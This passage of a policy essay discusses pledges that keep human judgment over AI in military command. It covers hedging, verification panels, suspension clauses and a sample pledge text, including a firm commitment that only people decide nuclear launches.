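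Whether a state is hedging also depends on what it has pledged, since hedging means preparing to do something it has promised not to do. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, by then one of its officials, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. The United States has ruled out so little below the nuclear level that it can prepare for a great deal of autonomy without hedging. The same preparations would look like hedging if it had firmly promised that officers would weigh every operational plan.

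### Insurance and its price

Defenders of hedging can fairly call it insurance. If the rival turns out to have cheated, a state with a tested system in reserve may lose only days, while an unprepared one would lose months. A rival that knows this has less to gain from cheating. Engineers who build delegated systems also learn how they fail, which helps the state deceive an enemy's software and recognise when a foreign headquarters relies on it. Generals might also accept a pledge that lets them prepare in this way, even if they would oppose one that left them helpless.

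Besides the expense of the software, hedging carries the risk that a rival will mistake it for the start of a breach. Xiao Qian, one of the Chinese contributors to Sisson's collection, describes American and Chinese competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. In the worked game, if hedging on both sides raised each one's chance of a false alarm from 5% to 10% per period, restraint would last about five periods on average, down from ten. The value of restraint to each state would fall from about 21 to 17, compared with 10 for permanent delegation.

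Those figures do not prove that hedging is a mistake, because they leave out the harm of losing a war in its first week, which is what the planners want to guard against. They do support choosing less provocative forms of hedging. Research and spare computing capacity will alarm a rival less than an exercise in which AI orders go out without a human reading them, although the exercise is also the best evidence that the system would work.

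### An unconditional core and a conditional margin

A state can make different kinds of pledge for different decisions. It could promise unconditionally that AI will never decide to launch nuclear weapons, and make its promise of human judgment in operational command conditional on its rivals' conduct. The unconditional pledge would cover the decision where a rival can gain least from the state's restraint, and the conditional pledge would cover the one where a government is most likely to want to be released from its promise.

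Published proposals come close to this but don't quite match it. The Senate committee's bill combines a flat nuclear ban with a looser standard for other force, but that standard is looser because it uses the word "appropriate", not because it depends on what rivals do. Kahl proposes that the United States and China add to their 2024 affirmation a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control. He also proposes mutual pledges that a person will authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. These peacetime pledges would not handicap commanders in war because they would not apply then.

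Sun Chenghao, another of the Chinese contributors, sorts systems by function. He would require people to approve or supervise what machines do in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal force, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems eventually run by themselves. None of the three proposals releases a state from its commitments because a rival has delegated decisions to machines.

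A margin that did so would need protection against governments deciding for themselves when their triggers have been met, as they have done with missiles and nuclear tests. Five features could help.

The pledge should require different kinds of evidence of delegation, such as captured instructions and a witness from inside the headquarters. In an earlier example, unusually fast orders raised the estimated probability of delegation from 10% to only 31%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64%, a third to 88% and a fourth to 97%. But four reports of fast orders would not be independent, because one efficient staff could explain them all.

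**A judge other than the military user.** Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that Directive 3000.09 does not make clear who determines what level of judgment is "appropriate". An office inside the ministry may be too weak to act as judge. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The judge would still depend on intelligence agencies for facts. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already orders those agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other countries use and govern it.

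A waiting period gives the accused state time to answer and analysts time to find their own mistakes. If it cleared up half of the false alarms in the game, restraint would last about 20 periods on average instead of ten.

Before delegating, a government can respond to a violation by other means. Sanctions, export limits and the dispersal of aircraft put pressure on the violator or blunt its advantage, and the government can reverse them more easily than it can retrain a staff.

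A release from a pledge should expire unless somebody renews it, so that the burden of proof stays with the state that wants to remain free of the pledge.

### A sample text

The following pledge is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> Only people will decide whether to launch our nuclear weapons, whatever any other state does. Except when intercepting incoming missiles, our forces will not carry out an operational plan until an officer with the authority, information and time to refuse it has weighed it. We may suspend this second promise toward a state, and only that state, if two conditions are met. A panel independent of the government and the armed forces must find clear evidence, of at least two different kinds, that the state has delegated such decisions. Other measures must also have failed to end the delegation within 30 days, or within 72 hours if that state is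 attacking us. Each suspension ends after six months unless the panel finds, on fresh evidence, that the delegation continues.

The panel could also be misled by a false alarm. Suppose analysts notice that a rival's orders go out within a minute of new information, and a defector says that its officers no longer read their plans. In fact, the staff prepared the plans in advance and the defector is exaggerating. The panel might wrongly call these two kinds of evidence clear. The rival then has 30 days to respond, perhaps by showing observers how its officers review a plan. Sun complains that human control is often little more than formal approval and says that states must be able to demonstrate that control. Here, demonstrating it would be the rival's only way to refute the charge.

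If the panel stays convinced, the suspension should at least end after six months. But by then the rival may have suspended a similar promise in reply, and the panel would find new, accurate evidence of delegation that its own false alarm had caused. The text should therefore also say that delegation which began after the panel's first finding does not justify a renewal.

Suppose the rival's leaked instructions require officers to approve every plan unread, and recorded orders confirm this. The government imposes sanctions and spreads out its aircraft. If the rival restores human judgment within 30 days, the promise stays in force. If it does not, the government may delegate against that rival but need not, and it would be wise to refrain if its own software makes serious mistakes. Limiting this exception to one enemy is harder than it was with gas, because officers who learn to approve plans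 unread against one country will probably do the same in the next war. The government might therefore need to confine delegation to a separate headquarters.

A new government hostile to the pledge could cancel it in a day if it is only a policy, as American presidents did with landmines, but would need the legislature if it is a statute. Leaving the panel's seats empty would not help, because the promise holds unless the panel makes a finding. The government would do better to appoint sympathetic members, or to decide that thirty seconds is enough time to refuse a plan. Staggered terms and a stated minimum time would make both harder. The text also doesn't cover withdrawal, and a clause requiring notice in peacetime would fill that gap.

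Suppose the rival attacks by surprise and destroys a third of the state's aircraft on the first day. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, the rival could hit 3,000 targets before the 72 hours ran out. The panel might still lack its evidence by then, although prisoners and captured computers could supply some. Losing the war would not by itself release the state from its pledge, which would still bind it if the enemy's officers were weighing their plans.

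A government in that position would probably break the promise or rush through a repeal. A shorter wait would help it a little, but would also make a mistaken release more likely when a mistake would do the most harm. The text works better if the panel has reached its finding before the war and the government has already paid for shelters, decoys and sensors. Even here, the state gives up little by keeping the nuclear promise, because delegating the launch decision would not save its aircraft.

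### Whether the margin weakens the core

A conditional margin could undermine the nuclear promise made alongside it. Officials who have publicly argued that a rival's conduct justifies delegating a campaign could use the same argument to justify delegating a launch. Current policy is mildly reassuring, since the United States has kept loose rules on conventional weapons for years without openly claiming the same freedom for nuclear launch. But nobody has yet suspended a margin, so the pressure this would put on the nuclear promise is untested.

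Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions pose a more serious danger. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites do so, and that separating the two missions may be impractical. After a suspension, an AI system running a conventional campaign might order a strike on a satellite that also carries the enemy's nuclear orders, and the enemy's leaders might take this for the start of a nuclear attack. People would still make every launch decision, as the core requires, but no person would have chosen to start the crisis. The core should therefore also require human judgment for any attack on a rival's nuclear forces or their warning and command systems, even when the margin is suspended. Kahl's proposed addition to the 2024 affirmation would cover part of this requirement.

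A right to suspend the promise also gives the state a justification for hedging, because the right is of little use unless a system that can operate without human review is ready. The text could allow exercises without human review only during a suspension. The state would then enter any suspension with an untested system. This might reassure its rival, though its own generals would dislike it.

Kahl's warning about transparency applies here too. A panel would need access to a headquarters to reach a sound finding, but that access could expose the headquarters' weaknesses. States may therefore refuse it, leaving the panel to rely on leaks and intercepted messages. If the panel often fails to reach a finding, the margin will in practice bind almost as firmly as the core. If its findings are often wrong, repeated suspensions could discredit both promises. A government can limit that damage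 by putting the promises in separate laws, so that suspending one leaves the other in force.
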